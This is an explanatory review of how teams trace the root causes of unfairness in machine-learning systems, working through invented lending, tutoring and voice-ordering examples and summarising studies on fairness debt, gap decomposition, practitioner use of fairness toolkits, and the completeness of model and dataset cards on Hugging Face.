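The lender could also report the gap as a ratio, saying that creditworthy people in group B are 2.2 times as likely to be rejected. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) prefers ratios because a difference can look harmless when errors are rare. With rates of 1% and 3%, the gap is two points, but one group faces three times the risk. However, ratios can make a trivial difference between two tiny rates look alarming. It is safest to report both groups' rates and let readers compare them.

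### Eight possible causes

The lender could use the eight root causes identified in *Software Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Freire and colleagues, 2024), a review of 39 software-engineering studies, as a list of places to look. The paper's term "fairness debt" builds on "technical debt", software engineers' name for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. With fairness debt, much of the later harm falls on people outside the company. The lending examples below are invented.

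| Root cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bias | Developers build in their own assumptions | A developer takes frequent job changes as a sign of unreliability and adds a penalty that hits seasonal workers |
| Requirements bias | The specification leaves some people out | The lender demands a payslip because nobody asked self-employed people how they prove their income |
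| Design bias | The interface or structure suits some users better | The form has room for one employer, so people with two part-time jobs enter only part of their income |
| Historical bias | The system carries past unfairness forward | The model learns from loan officers who used to refuse people from certain districts |
| Training bias | The training data are inaccurate or unrepresentative | Almost none of the training files belong to recent immigrants |
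| Model bias | The mathematics simplifies too much | The model assumes that a longer credit history always means less risk |
| Testing bias | The tests do not look for unfairness | The team checks overall accuracy and never compares groups |
| Societal bias | Inequality outside the company shapes the result | Employers underpay women, and the model then rejects them for low income |

Design bias appears in 14 of the 39 studies reviewed, training bias in 10 and societal bias in 2. These counts reflect what software-engineering researchers published in a few leading conferences and journals, so they do not show which causes do the most harm.

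The categories also overlap. If many applicants in group B have no income record on file, the cause could be a requirement they cannot meet, a badly designed form, poor data or the kind of work open to them. The list is therefore more useful for finding questions to investigate than for deciding which cause is responsible.

Some causes leave signs that a team can notice early. For *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), researchers interviewed or surveyed 25 professionals on four AI projects at a Brazilian software company. Participants described warning signs such as training a model only on pictures of people against a plain background, and accepting 90% accuracy when the model gets one whole category wrong. Another participant mentioned forms that lack fields for social identification. The interviewers read out the eight causes and asked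 about each, so the answers are not independent evidence that the list is complete.

### Splitting the gap by missing records

The second lender suspects the income records and sorts its test files accordingly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Files without an income record | 625 | 700 |
| Rejected among these | 250 (40%) | 280 (40%) |
| Complete files | 9,375 | 900 |
| Rejected among these | 750 (8%) | 72 (8%) |
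| Rejected in total | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 352 of 1,600 (22%) |

The model treats the two groups alike once their files are alike. But 43.75% of group B's files lack the record, against 6.25% of group A's, and a missing record raises the rejection rate by 32 points. Multiplying the two differences gives the whole gap:

(0.4375 − 0.0625) × (0.40 − 0.08) = 0.375 × 0.32 = 0.12

Economists call this kind of calculation an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. The "explained" part of a gap comes from differences in what the groups' files contain, and the "unexplained" part from differences in how the model treats similar files. Here the explained part accounts for the whole 12-point gap.

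In real data, how much of a gap a factor explains usually depends on which group is the reference. Suppose the model rejected 50% of group B's files that lacked a record, instead of 40%. The gap would grow to 16.4 points, and missing records would explain 12 of them using group A's rejection rates, or 15.8 using group B's. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that the choice can even reverse the conclusion. In one set of intensive-care patients, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the men's death rate. With men as the reference group, the same differences lowered it by 0.7 points, although that figure could be due to chance.

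Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both calculations. More advanced models did not solve the problem. A linear model gave at least one contradictory sign in 27 of 139 versions of the data, and a large pretrained model did so in 76, though most of these reversals were not statistically significant.

Someone also has to think of sorting by income record. Blau and Fariha (2025) automate part of this in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, with a method that finds the subgroups where a disparity is largest and looks for factors that cause it to grow or shrink. An automated search would still miss a badly worded question on the application form unless the data recorded which form each applicant had used.

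### Bias, variance and noise

A lender that knows the errors cluster in incomplete files still doesn't know whether it needs a better model, more borrowers to train it on, or more information about each borrower. Chen and colleagues split a gap between groups into three parts, each corresponding to one of these remedies.

If a team trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size, most of the models will agree on a verdict for any one applicant. The best possible verdict for that applicant is the one that would be right most often for people with exactly the same file.

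- **Noise** is the error that remains even with the best possible verdict, because people with identical files can behave differently.
- **Bias** is the error that arises when the majority of the models disagree with the best possible verdict. It is a statistical term here and does not imply prejudice.
- **Variance** is the error that arises because individual models stray from the majority, depending on which sample they happened to learn from.

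A group's expected error rate is the sum of these parts, so the gap is the sum of the differences between them:

gap = |(noise_B − noise_A) + (bias_B − bias_A) + (variance_B − variance_A)|

For yes-or-no decisions, the parts of the error have weights, which can be negative. For instance, a model that disagrees with a wrong majority is right by luck, and this reduces the error.

If bias differs between the groups, the lender should try a more flexible model. If variance differs, it should collect more training examples, especially from the group with fewer. If noise differs, neither step will be enough, and the lender needs to record new information about each applicant. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs, any model that closes the gap without extra information must perform worse than the best possible model.

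The missing income records seem to cause noise, because without them the model cannot tell a reliable applicant from an unreliable one. They could also cause bias if the software treats a blank as an income of zero. In that case, a better model could make better decisions from the same incomplete files, and an engineer might fix the problem in an afternoon.

A team can estimate variance by retraining its model on different samples, but noise and bias are hard to tell apart when the data has many variables. Comparing two models on the same data helps, because the noise is the same for both. A team can also plot each group's errors as the training set grows and estimate where the curves would level off.

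Chen and colleagues tried this on three datasets, and the suggested remedy differed each time:

- **Income:** A model predicted which people in US census data earned more than $50,000. It missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men, although the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain that difference. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap by 40%. Among managers and executives the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, which suggests that finer job categories might help.
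- **Deaths in intensive care:** A model predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 patients. For cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More patients seemed unlikely to help, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.
- **Book ratings:** A model predicted ratings from the text of reviews, only 18% of which concerned books by women. Its errors were larger for those books, but adding more of these reviews to the training data appeared able to remove the gap completely.

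The method treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If loan officers had wrongly marked some people in group B as defaulters, a model that reproduced those mistakes would score well, and all three parts of the split could be small. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in the outcomes, so their split cannot replace the wider list of causes.

Than derives similar sources of disparity from theory: uncertainty in the task (noise), limited data and the choice of model. One theorem shows that when noise differs between groups, equalising error rates can mean more errors for one group than necessary. For example, suppose even the best possible model misclassifies 15% of group B, counting both wrongful rejections and missed defaults. Any model with equal error rates must then misclassify at least 15% of group A, even if a much lower rate was possible for that group.

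Than also argues that clean data cannot guarantee equal error rates, because a small group provides few examples for training a model. That is plausible, but the inequality offered as support is weak. Its worst-case bound is that the expected ratio between the groups' error rates is at least one quarter, and equal rates, with a ratio of one, also satisfy that.

### Changing the cut-off or repairing the records

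The second lender could close its gap immediately by lowering the cut-off for group B. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes this approach and applies it to about 300,000 US credit scores. Each group gets its own cut-off, so that the same share of people who would repay qualifies for a loan in every group. The lender could instead obtain the missing income records. If the restored files then had the same outcomes as complete ones, the results would be as follows.

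| Creditworthy people rejected | Now | Lower cut-off for B | All records restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 800 (8%) |
| Group B | 352 (22%) | 160 (10%) | 128 (8%) |
| Total | 1,352 | 1,160 | 928 |

Both options bring the gap to zero, but restoring the records prevents 424 wrongful rejections and the lower cut-off prevents 192. The new cut-off does not help the 250 people in group A who have no income record and whom the model rejects. It would also treat people in the same position differently, since an applicant from group B without a record would have a better chance than one from group A. And the lender would accept more people in group B who go on to default, which would cost it money and leave them with debts they cannot pay.

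A separate cut-off may also be illegal. Blattner and Nelson note that US credit-scoring models generally may not use protected characteristics such as race.

Repairing records is slower and takes staff time, and some applicants may have no record to find because they work for cash. If the law allows it, the lender could lower the cut-off while it repairs the files. It would then have to raise it again as more files became complete, or it would start favouring group B.

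Blattner and Nelson studied the US mortgage market by linking credit reports for 50 million people to data on property, lenders and income. They found that a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority and low-income applicants. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training helped much. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer past loans or shorter histories, explained about half of the gap in predictive power.

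In a simulation of lending, making the scores equally precise for everyone cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half. No lender had made this change in practice, and the simulation held the rest of the market constant. The result still suggests that better information can matter more than a better model, and that a real disparity will often have other causes too.

### Testing whether the missing records are the cause

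The lender's calculation shows where the wrongful rejections are, but not that restoring the records would prevent them. People without an income record may also have irregular earnings. If so, the model might reject them just as often even if their income were recorded, and the missing record would only be correlated with the real cause.

*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) examines this problem using the wage gap between Black and white men in the United States. An earlier analysis had found that differences in teenage test scores accounted for 72% of the gap. But growing up poor can lower both test scores and later wages, so some of that 72% might be due to childhood circumstances. After allowing for this, Jackson and VanderWeele estimated that equalising test scores alone would reduce the gap by 66%. The estimate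 depends on having measured everything that affects both scores and wages, which nobody can fully check from survey data.

An easier option for the lender is to run an experiment. It could choose half of the 1,325 incomplete files at random, ask only those applicants for proof of income, and then score both halves with the same model. Random selection makes the halves alike, on average, in everything else, including how regular people's earnings are. If the lender instead restored records only for applicants who answered its first email, it might select people with steadier jobs and mistakenly attribute their better results to the records.

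If the rejection rate fell to about 8% in the restored half and stayed near 40% in the other, the missing records would be the cause. If both stayed near 40%, the lender would have to look for another cause. A fairly small experiment could be enough. With 100 files in each half, a true difference of 32 percentage points would typically give a confidence interval of about 21 to 43 points.

The lender should count every file it selected, including those where it found no proof of income, because leaving them out would again favour people with steady jobs. It should also look at each group separately. If the rate among restored files fell to 8% in group A but only to 20% in group B, repairing every file would still leave a gap of about five points.

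If the result were clear, the next question would be why group B's records are missing. Perhaps the lender accepts only electronic payslips, and people in group B tend to work for small firms that issue paper ones. The root cause would then be the lender's rule, which it can change. If the lender restored old files but kept the rule, the next applicants would have the same problem.

### Fairness Hazard Analysis

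A team can also look for causes before any disparity appears. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapt a method that safety engineers use to anticipate accidents. It examines the whole process, including the people and rules around the software, in four steps:

1. Draw the process, with everyone involved, each decision and the information that passes between them.
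2. Go through the drawing and list the points where unfair treatment could arise.
3. Work out how each hazard could affect later decisions, then rate its impact from "none" to "critical" and its likelihood from "rare" to "systemic". A table combines the ratings, so a hazard with moderate impact that is likely to occur has a medium-high risk.
4. Propose a change to the process for each hazard, such as a second reviewer or written criteria.

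Twelve academics in two focus groups found the method clear but considered the ratings subjective. Broccia and colleagues then applied the method to recruitment at a manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and a university school with about 150. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the steps and other elements in the process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%. Some hazards had nothing to do with AI, such as tired reviewers judging later applications differently. Others were new, including that candidates might gain an advantage by preparing with the same language model that wrote the interview questions.

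Staff thought most of the hazards were realistic, but they didn't accept all of the remedies. The manufacturer's representative called the risk from differently formatted CVs "super realistic" but rejected a standard template as too impersonal. At the school, staff rejected the claim that nobody oversaw the process, because one of them already oversaw it. They also pointed to informal cases that the drawing had left out.

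Two analysts worked through each process independently, and only 13 of the 29 hazards were found by both. They kept the other 16 after discussion, so a different pair might well have produced a different list. The eight fairness-debt causes were useful prompts but did not cover everything the analysts found.

Neither organisation had made the proposed changes, so the study cannot show that the changes make recruitment fairer. Broccia and colleagues did not test whether the risk ratings were reliable, and the researcher who had led the method's development also led the analysis. Only three staff members, all responsible for recruitment, gave feedback, and no job candidates took part.

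## How product teams look for the causes of unfairness

The lender's experiment depends on knowing each applicant's group, having records to restore and being free to rerun the model. Product teams often start with much less, sometimes only an angry online post about a photo caption.

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) is the first systematic study of how product teams deal with unfairness. The researchers interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. The products included image captioning, web search, chatbots and automated essay scoring. Interviewees described fairness problems their teams had met, then imagined returning to those problems with an oracle that could answer any question. The researchers learned from the interviewees' questions what teams could not find out for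 themselves.

These interviewees were probably more motivated than most. The researchers sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and many people they contacted declined because they feared more bad press. In the survey, by contrast, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

### Data before models

At the time, most research on fairness in machine learning treated the training data as fixed and offered ways to correct the model. Unlike most researchers who download a public dataset, companies can often choose their data. About 65% of survey respondents said their team had some control over collecting or selecting data, and most interviewees said their teams saw the data as the most important place to intervene. Of the 21% whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73%, or only about 40 people, had collected more training data, the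 most common remedy. Their choice does not show that the data was usually at fault.

Collecting more data can be expensive, and teams may have to guess whether it will help. One image-captioning team started with it by default, while another treated it as a last resort because of the cost. Developers relied on experience to estimate how many new examples they needed. One said the estimates were often wrong and that it could take two weeks to find out. Plotting each group's errors as the training set grows, as Chen and colleagues did, would give a team a better basis for these estimates than intuition.

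Few teams had a procedure for deciding what data to collect. A software engineer called the practice "almost like the wild west", and a data scientist said the team collected whatever was available. Yet the data a team lacks can be quite specific. To mark African American students fairly, one essay-scoring model needed high-scoring essays by those students, but the collected data contained very few. An engineer on the team did not know how to find more without paying people to score every essay.

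The same team suspected that its human scorers were part of the problem. The engineer wanted to rewrite essays in a different group's style of English, keeping the content the same, and give them to the scorers without telling them. This would test whether the style itself affected the marks. The engineer had no tool to do the rewriting, but current language models could probably do it.

### Blind spots

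A team can compare only the groups it has thought of. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that for software that assesses writing, the important difference might be whether someone is a native speaker. Some teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong, and a few asked job candidates about fairness to find people good at spotting bias. Even so, 51% of survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release.

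Blind spots can also hinder a team after it learns of a problem. Customers complained that an image-captioning product recognised major celebrities from some countries but misidentified those from others. The team could try to fix this by adding photographs, but nobody on it knew what all the missing celebrities looked like, so a developer who could check a picture of Beyoncé could not check one of a star from Taiwan.

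Commercial priorities also lead teams to overlook some unfairness. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, researchers interviewed and ran workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies, and found that teams prioritised customers over marginalised groups because of business goals. Such a team may test thoroughly for the people who buy its product and miss others it affects.

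### Finding the source, or patching the result

Before looking for a cause, a team has to decide whether a complaint is a one-off. A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that a hundred similar examples would make it much easier to persuade co-workers that a problem was real. The manager also wanted help finding the faulty component, since many products chain several models together. Other interviewees could not tell whether to change the model, the data, the training objective or the final output, and some had wasted a lot of time on dead ends.

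Several teams preferred small local patches because they worried that a deeper change would make the product worse for other users in ways their metrics would not show. A carefully designed test set revealed that one team's image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team traced the problem to an imbalance in the training data, then replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" in the captions with "healthcare professional". The new captions were no longer wrong, but the change could not teach the model to recognise a female doctor, and it made captions less informative for everyone.

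Some patches may be reasonable when the alternative is months of data collection. But interviewees said that blocking certain outputs, or refusing to respond to certain inputs, sometimes created new unfairness for particular groups of users.

### Practitioners using toolkits

Fairness toolkits are meant to speed up the search for causes. IBM's AIF360, for example, offers more than 70 metrics and nine methods for reducing disparities. Interviews about past projects reveal little about how people use such software, so two groups of researchers gave practitioners a task.

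Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, worked with 11 practitioners who had run into fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Each received data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to predict who needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long session, they then explored AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn and used one of them to check and correct their model, thinking aloud as they worked.

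Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address, and none of the seven considered whether other features might act as proxies for them. This approach can make disparities worse, and a team that also deletes those features from its test data can no longer detect the problem.

The toolkits also affected what the models predicted. Seven participants had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. If the categories are "pass" and "fail", the prediction no longer distinguishes a pupil likely to barely pass from one likely to be at the top of the class. Passi and Barocas had seen available data influence a team's choice of target, and in this study the available software also influenced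 it.

Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to reason through what a particular metric or sensitive feature would mean for the pupils. The participants had limited time, an unfamiliar subject and no access to the education experts several said they would consult, so they may have been less careful than usual. But in the accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would also look for the fastest solution at work.

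The second study, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), compared 20 practitioners who already used a toolkit with ten who had no practical experience of fairness work. All of them described how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten without experience then had a tutorial on one toolkit and did a second task, predicting who would use medical services heavily.

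Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards they talked about unfair outputs, compared metrics and suggested remedies. But 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically, applying every available metric without considering what each one meant, or accepting a model once a few metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. The 12 included six of the ten newcomers but only two of the 11 most experienced participants. One participant said that for many companies fairness was "just a small checkbox".

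The tutorial may explain only part of the newcomers' progress. Between tasks, they also answered a researcher's questions about possible harms, and some said this conversation helped them more than the software. The study had no group that received the questions without the toolkit. Discussion does seem to matter, because all ten participants who had learned about fairness by working with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the use. But people who seek out such conversations may be more thoughtful to begin with.

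### A better metric with the same cause

Balayn and colleagues warn that the methods in toolkits may not address the root causes of unfairness. Suppose a school with two sites uses a model to offer tutoring to pupils likely to fail. The model misses 15% of the pupils who go on to fail at the main site (30 of 200) and 40% at the second site (40 of 100). Teachers at the second site take attendance on paper and nobody types it in, so the software shows no absences for any pupil there.

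As in the lender's case, a toolkit can close the gap by lowering the cut-off, here until the model misses only 15 of the 100 at the second site. The attendance file is still wrong, so the system that uses it to warn parents about truancy still sends no warnings. Because the fairness report no longer shows a gap, the next data scientist has little reason to look at attendance.

### The usual suspects in 2024

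Interviews from June and July 2024 suggest that teams still look for the causes of unfairness mainly in the data. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, interviewed 22 professionals on four projects, including a sign-language translator and a facial-recognition system. Teams suspected bias when results did not match reality or when the software worked better for some people than for others. One team understood the problem when its model recognised only actions performed by white people. Remedies included cleaning the data, adding more varied examples and retraining the model.

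Of the eight root causes that the lender could use as a checklist, these professionals seldom mentioned past unfairness or faulty requirements. Data problems may be more common. But data scientists were also the largest group in the sample, and they can change data, whereas questioning a requirement means going back to a client or a manager. One interviewee said that when a team facing repeated problems went back to the research literature to look for other models, the client often asked, "Okay, but what about the software?"

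The paper also lists diverse teams and ethical reviews among the strategies in use, but the evidence for these is weaker. One participant described work a team had done, tracing a biased response to find out why the model had produced it. Another only gave an opinion, that ethical analysis "helps ensure the model aligns with fairness standards". De Souza Santos and colleagues do not report how many teams used each strategy or whether any strategy removed a disparity.

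### Legal review early, fairness review late

In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues mapped how fairness work fits into building recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, products or jobs people see. In 2022, they interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. Some of these companies may work differently now.

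When engineers request data at the start, the legal team tells them which features they may not use. Engineers then build the model and search by hand for odd results. All 11 said their company had a fairness team, but it typically gave feedback only once the model was running with real users. Most could decide for themselves whether to act on that feedback. One said the team would normally just remove a feature if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work needed "another broader discussion". Requests that take the least work are therefore the most likely to be met, even though removing a feature may leave the cause of the unfairness in place, as it could have done in the tutoring task.

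Engineers spoke warmly of the lawyers, whose instructions were explicit, but found the fairness team's advice harder to turn into changes to a complex model. The study did not include the lawyers or the fairness specialists, who might describe these exchanges differently.

Some causes appear only after launch. A recommender system influences what people click, and those clicks become its next training data, so a small early advantage for popular creators can grow. Old data cannot fully reproduce this feedback loop. After launch, the engineers were busy keeping the service running and did not treat unfairness as being as urgent as a breakdown. They typically wrote more than five new fairness metrics per project. Half of the interviewees had trouble reusing metrics from earlier projects, partly because nobody had recorded the context.

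### Missing information about groups

Many teams cannot measure a disparity because they do not know who their users are. Holstein and colleagues found that companies with products for US schools usually could not collect individual pupils' race or gender because of privacy law or school policy. Some teams knew the make-up of a whole school or region, but that can mislead. One interviewee pointed out that perhaps only gifted pupils, or only those in remedial classes, used the product.

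A team working on automated hiring tried to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses with a tool it called the "SETHtimator", but decided the tool was too unreliable to use. Wrong guesses could hide a real disparity or create a false one, and the team would have to investigate the tool as well as the hiring system. Researchers have proposed encryption that would let companies use data on sex and ethnicity only for fairness tests. Interviewees thought the harder job would be convincing customers and policymakers that the encryption was safe.

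A lack of power and access still constrains fairness evaluation in companies, according to *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025), which also identifies competing interests and the need to win managers' support as constraints. Smith and colleagues interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry, and Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), discusses the interviews at greater length. Two participants had worked without the demographic data they needed. Others wanted to ask users about unfairness but had no access to them, or worked for companies that saw such questions about unreleased products as a publicity risk.

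### Who owns the fix

A team may trace unfairness to a component that another team or company controls. Suppose a grocery app takes spoken orders. A supplier's software turns speech into text, the app team's own model works out what the customer wants, and another team's search engine finds the product. Out of 500 orders from people with a certain regional accent, 120 go wrong (24%), compared with 50 out of 500 (10%) from everyone else.

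To find the faulty component, the team can transcribe all 1,000 recordings by hand and feed the correct text into the rest of the system. If the failures drop to 35 and 30, the gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to one, so the supplier's software causes nearly all of the original gap. If the gap stays at 14 points, the team would next look at its own model, which might not know regional words for food.

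The app team cannot retrain the supplier's model, but it can send the supplier the results, look for another supplier or ask customers to confirm each order on the screen. Asking customers to confirm is the quickest option, but those with the accent would still have to correct more mistakes than other customers.

Inside companies, the people who evaluate fairness often belong to a different team from those who build the model. One expert told Smith that if you do not own the model, "there's not much you can do" without the product team's support. Product teams sometimes said they were interested but asked this expert to come back in three to six months. The expert found that reasonable, though users would live with the disparity in the meantime. Another expert saw an advantage in keeping the teams separate, since those who build models are under pressure to release them quickly.

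Practitioners also disagree about who should be responsible. Some of the people Balayn and colleagues interviewed thought it should be the developers, who know the system best. Others named senior managers or an ethics committee. Few participants worked in organisations that had settled the question. Participants often said whoever asked for the model made the final decision about using it.

Smith and colleagues argue that under these conditions people settle for a satisfactory result instead of the best one. They begin with harms they already know about, compare only a few groups and choose metrics that executives will understand. This seems a sensible way to choose a starting point. Smith also describes people replacing comparisons between groups with one figure for the whole system, a compromise that is harder to defend.

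### Where the search can fit

Companies already have several routines in which someone could look for a cause of unfairness. The middle column of the table lists what practitioners said they did. Researchers watched people work only in the toolkit study by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues and, to some extent, in the one by Balayn and colleagues. Both studies used set tasks. The right-hand column lists proposals that none of these studies tested.

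| Routine | Reported by practitioners | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Data-quality checks | Lawyers review requests for data; teams inspect the training data after skewed results | Guide collectors towards missing examples while they are still collecting |
| Error review | Teams design test sets around suspected problems; engineers search by hand for odd results | Use tools that find more cases like a reported one |
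| Launch review | A fairness team gives feedback, usually optional, once real users are testing the model | Involve the fairness team when the project starts |
| Incident handling | Teams learn of problems from customer service and social media; some tell users that a fix is coming | Track fairness problems in the way engineers track software bugs |

Error review is probably the easiest place to start, because the team is already looking at mistakes and can sort them by group, missing information or component. The data-quality check can then cover whatever the sorting turns up, such as the school's attendance records. A launch review is a good time to ask whether the team has removed a cause or only adjusted the output, but it comes too late for a cause that would take months to fix.

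A drawback of incident handling is that somebody has to be harmed first. Smith accepts that evaluating a system after complaints may still be worthwhile where a company permits nothing earlier. A complaint at least gives the team a concrete case to reproduce. The bug tracker that Yan and colleagues suggest could also make ownership clearer if every entry had to name a person responsible for the fix. However, that person might work for another team and ask for three to six months to make it.

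## Counts of model and dataset documentation

A team that traces an unfair result to someone else's model or dataset depends on the maker's documentation. Researchers have counted how often makers publish it. Most of these counts use Hugging Face, where anyone can download thousands of model and dataset cards and search them with software.

### Hugging Face in 2022 and 2023

On 4 July 2022, Hugging Face held 55,280 models and 6,758 datasets. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 21,902 of the models (40%) and 1,925 of the datasets (28%) had a card with any text in it.

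*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face (43%) in October 2022. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 7,433 of the site's 24,065 datasets (31%) had a card with text in March 2023, and another 6,578 had an empty card.

These shares are low partly because the site holds many obscure uploads. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of model downloads, and datasets with cards for 95.0% of dataset downloads. Well-known datasets therefore usually have some documentation, even though most datasets on the site have none.

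Popular datasets also had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five sections that Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Good cards may attract users, but the makers of popular datasets may also have more time or more reason to write them. Liang and colleagues tested the first explanation more directly by adding cards to 42 models.

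For models, Liang and colleagues searched each card for keywords to see which sections it contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The evaluation and limitations sections, which an RAI practitioner would probably read first, each appeared in fewer than one in five model cards. Evaluations also tended to report one figure for the whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card around separate results for each group. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

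Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 model cards by hand. Only one had a section on ethical considerations, and only one had a section on caveats and recommendations. These results are probably compatible with the much higher figure of 17.4% for limitations sections, because Mitchell and colleagues proposed the first two headings, whereas Hugging Face's own guidelines use "Limitations".

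The same researchers read 321 dataset cards. Only 12% had information about the people who labelled the data, and 18% about the people it came from. The Google reviewers lacked this kind of detail and could not judge a dataset of 30,000 images until the team explained its labelling.

### Audits and counts up to 2026

Other researchers have checked fewer documents in more detail. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, examined 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. They first published the audit in 2023, so it describes roughly the same period as the counts above.

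Rondina and colleagues turned the questions in datasheets and similar frameworks into yes-or-no items and checked them against the pages where users download datasets. Very few datasets had even half of the information there. Almost all the pages described tasks people had already used the data for, but only 19 gave the dates of collection and only two named uses to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on whether those people had consented. Rondina and colleagues read only the download pages, so accompanying research papers may have filled some of the gaps.

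Documentation differed greatly between sites. Every dataset on OpenML and the UC Irvine site had licence information, compared with 12 of the 25 on Hugging Face. Almost all the Hugging Face datasets had links to papers or systems that used the data, but none on Kaggle or OpenML did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the fields each site builds into its pages. If they are right, adding a field may improve documentation faster than appealing to individual uploaders.

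In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face and classed each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test results. About 65% covered safety tests and about 60% covered bias and fairness, but often only superficially. They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A search for one heading will therefore miss a lot of relevant text.

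*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, about 53 times as many as in July 2022, so percentages from 2022 can no longer describe the site. The study scored models by how much of an AI bill of materials (a machine-readable inventory of what went into a system) software could fill in from the model's page. The 97,940 models with valid scores averaged 54.31 out of 100, and model-card documentation was one of the weaker categories.

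Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found model cards for 498. They found safety information for 376 models (75.2%), a licence for 425 and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for 106.

Within this group, the more popular models did not have more safety terms in their cards. The number of terms depended more on the developer, with many in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. This is consistent with the earlier findings about popularity, because those compared well-known models and datasets with ones that hardly anyone used.

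Model cards for popular models still include example code more often than information about risks or appropriate use. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 such cards. Seventeen contained example code, while 12 had any information on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. These cards were about twice as long as is typical for popular models, so the usual coverage of risks may be worse.

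### What a filled heading can hide

Counts of headings can overstate how much is documented, because a heading may have nothing useful beneath it. In the sample of Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, 52.4% of model cards had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all the cards had the heading with no text, so only about one card in five had anything written there. In another 21.6% of cards, the model details section contained other information instead.

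Yang and colleagues found that most of the 100 top dataset cards had text in all five sections, but the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of their text.

Software can also produce the text. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 matched the wording that two automatic model-building tools insert. Such a section doesn't show that the developer thought about emissions, though an automatic emissions figure may well be more reliable than one typed in by hand. Counting headings gives the section the same weight as one that took a week to research.

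Keyword searches can also count irrelevant text. Chae and colleagues searched for terms linked to 12 kinds of risk and report that 256 of the 500 models had terms in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That category's list includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertises "strong reasoning capabilities" would count. The same phrase would count towards information security, their most common category, with 288 models. The share of cards with real safety information is probably well below 75.2%.

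None of these counts measured whether the cards were accurate. Checking the lender's figure of 21% wrongful rejections for borrowers under 30 would require the model and the 12,000 test loans. Chae and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues (2023) that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance others got using the models.

### Documents kept inside companies

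Counts of public documentation are poor evidence of how well companies document their own products. The lender would have no reason to put its loan model on Hugging Face, so its model card would not appear in any of these studies, however good it was. Many of the 20,455 accounts whose models Liang and colleagues counted may have belonged to students or hobbyists, whose habits are weak evidence of how a bank documents its models.

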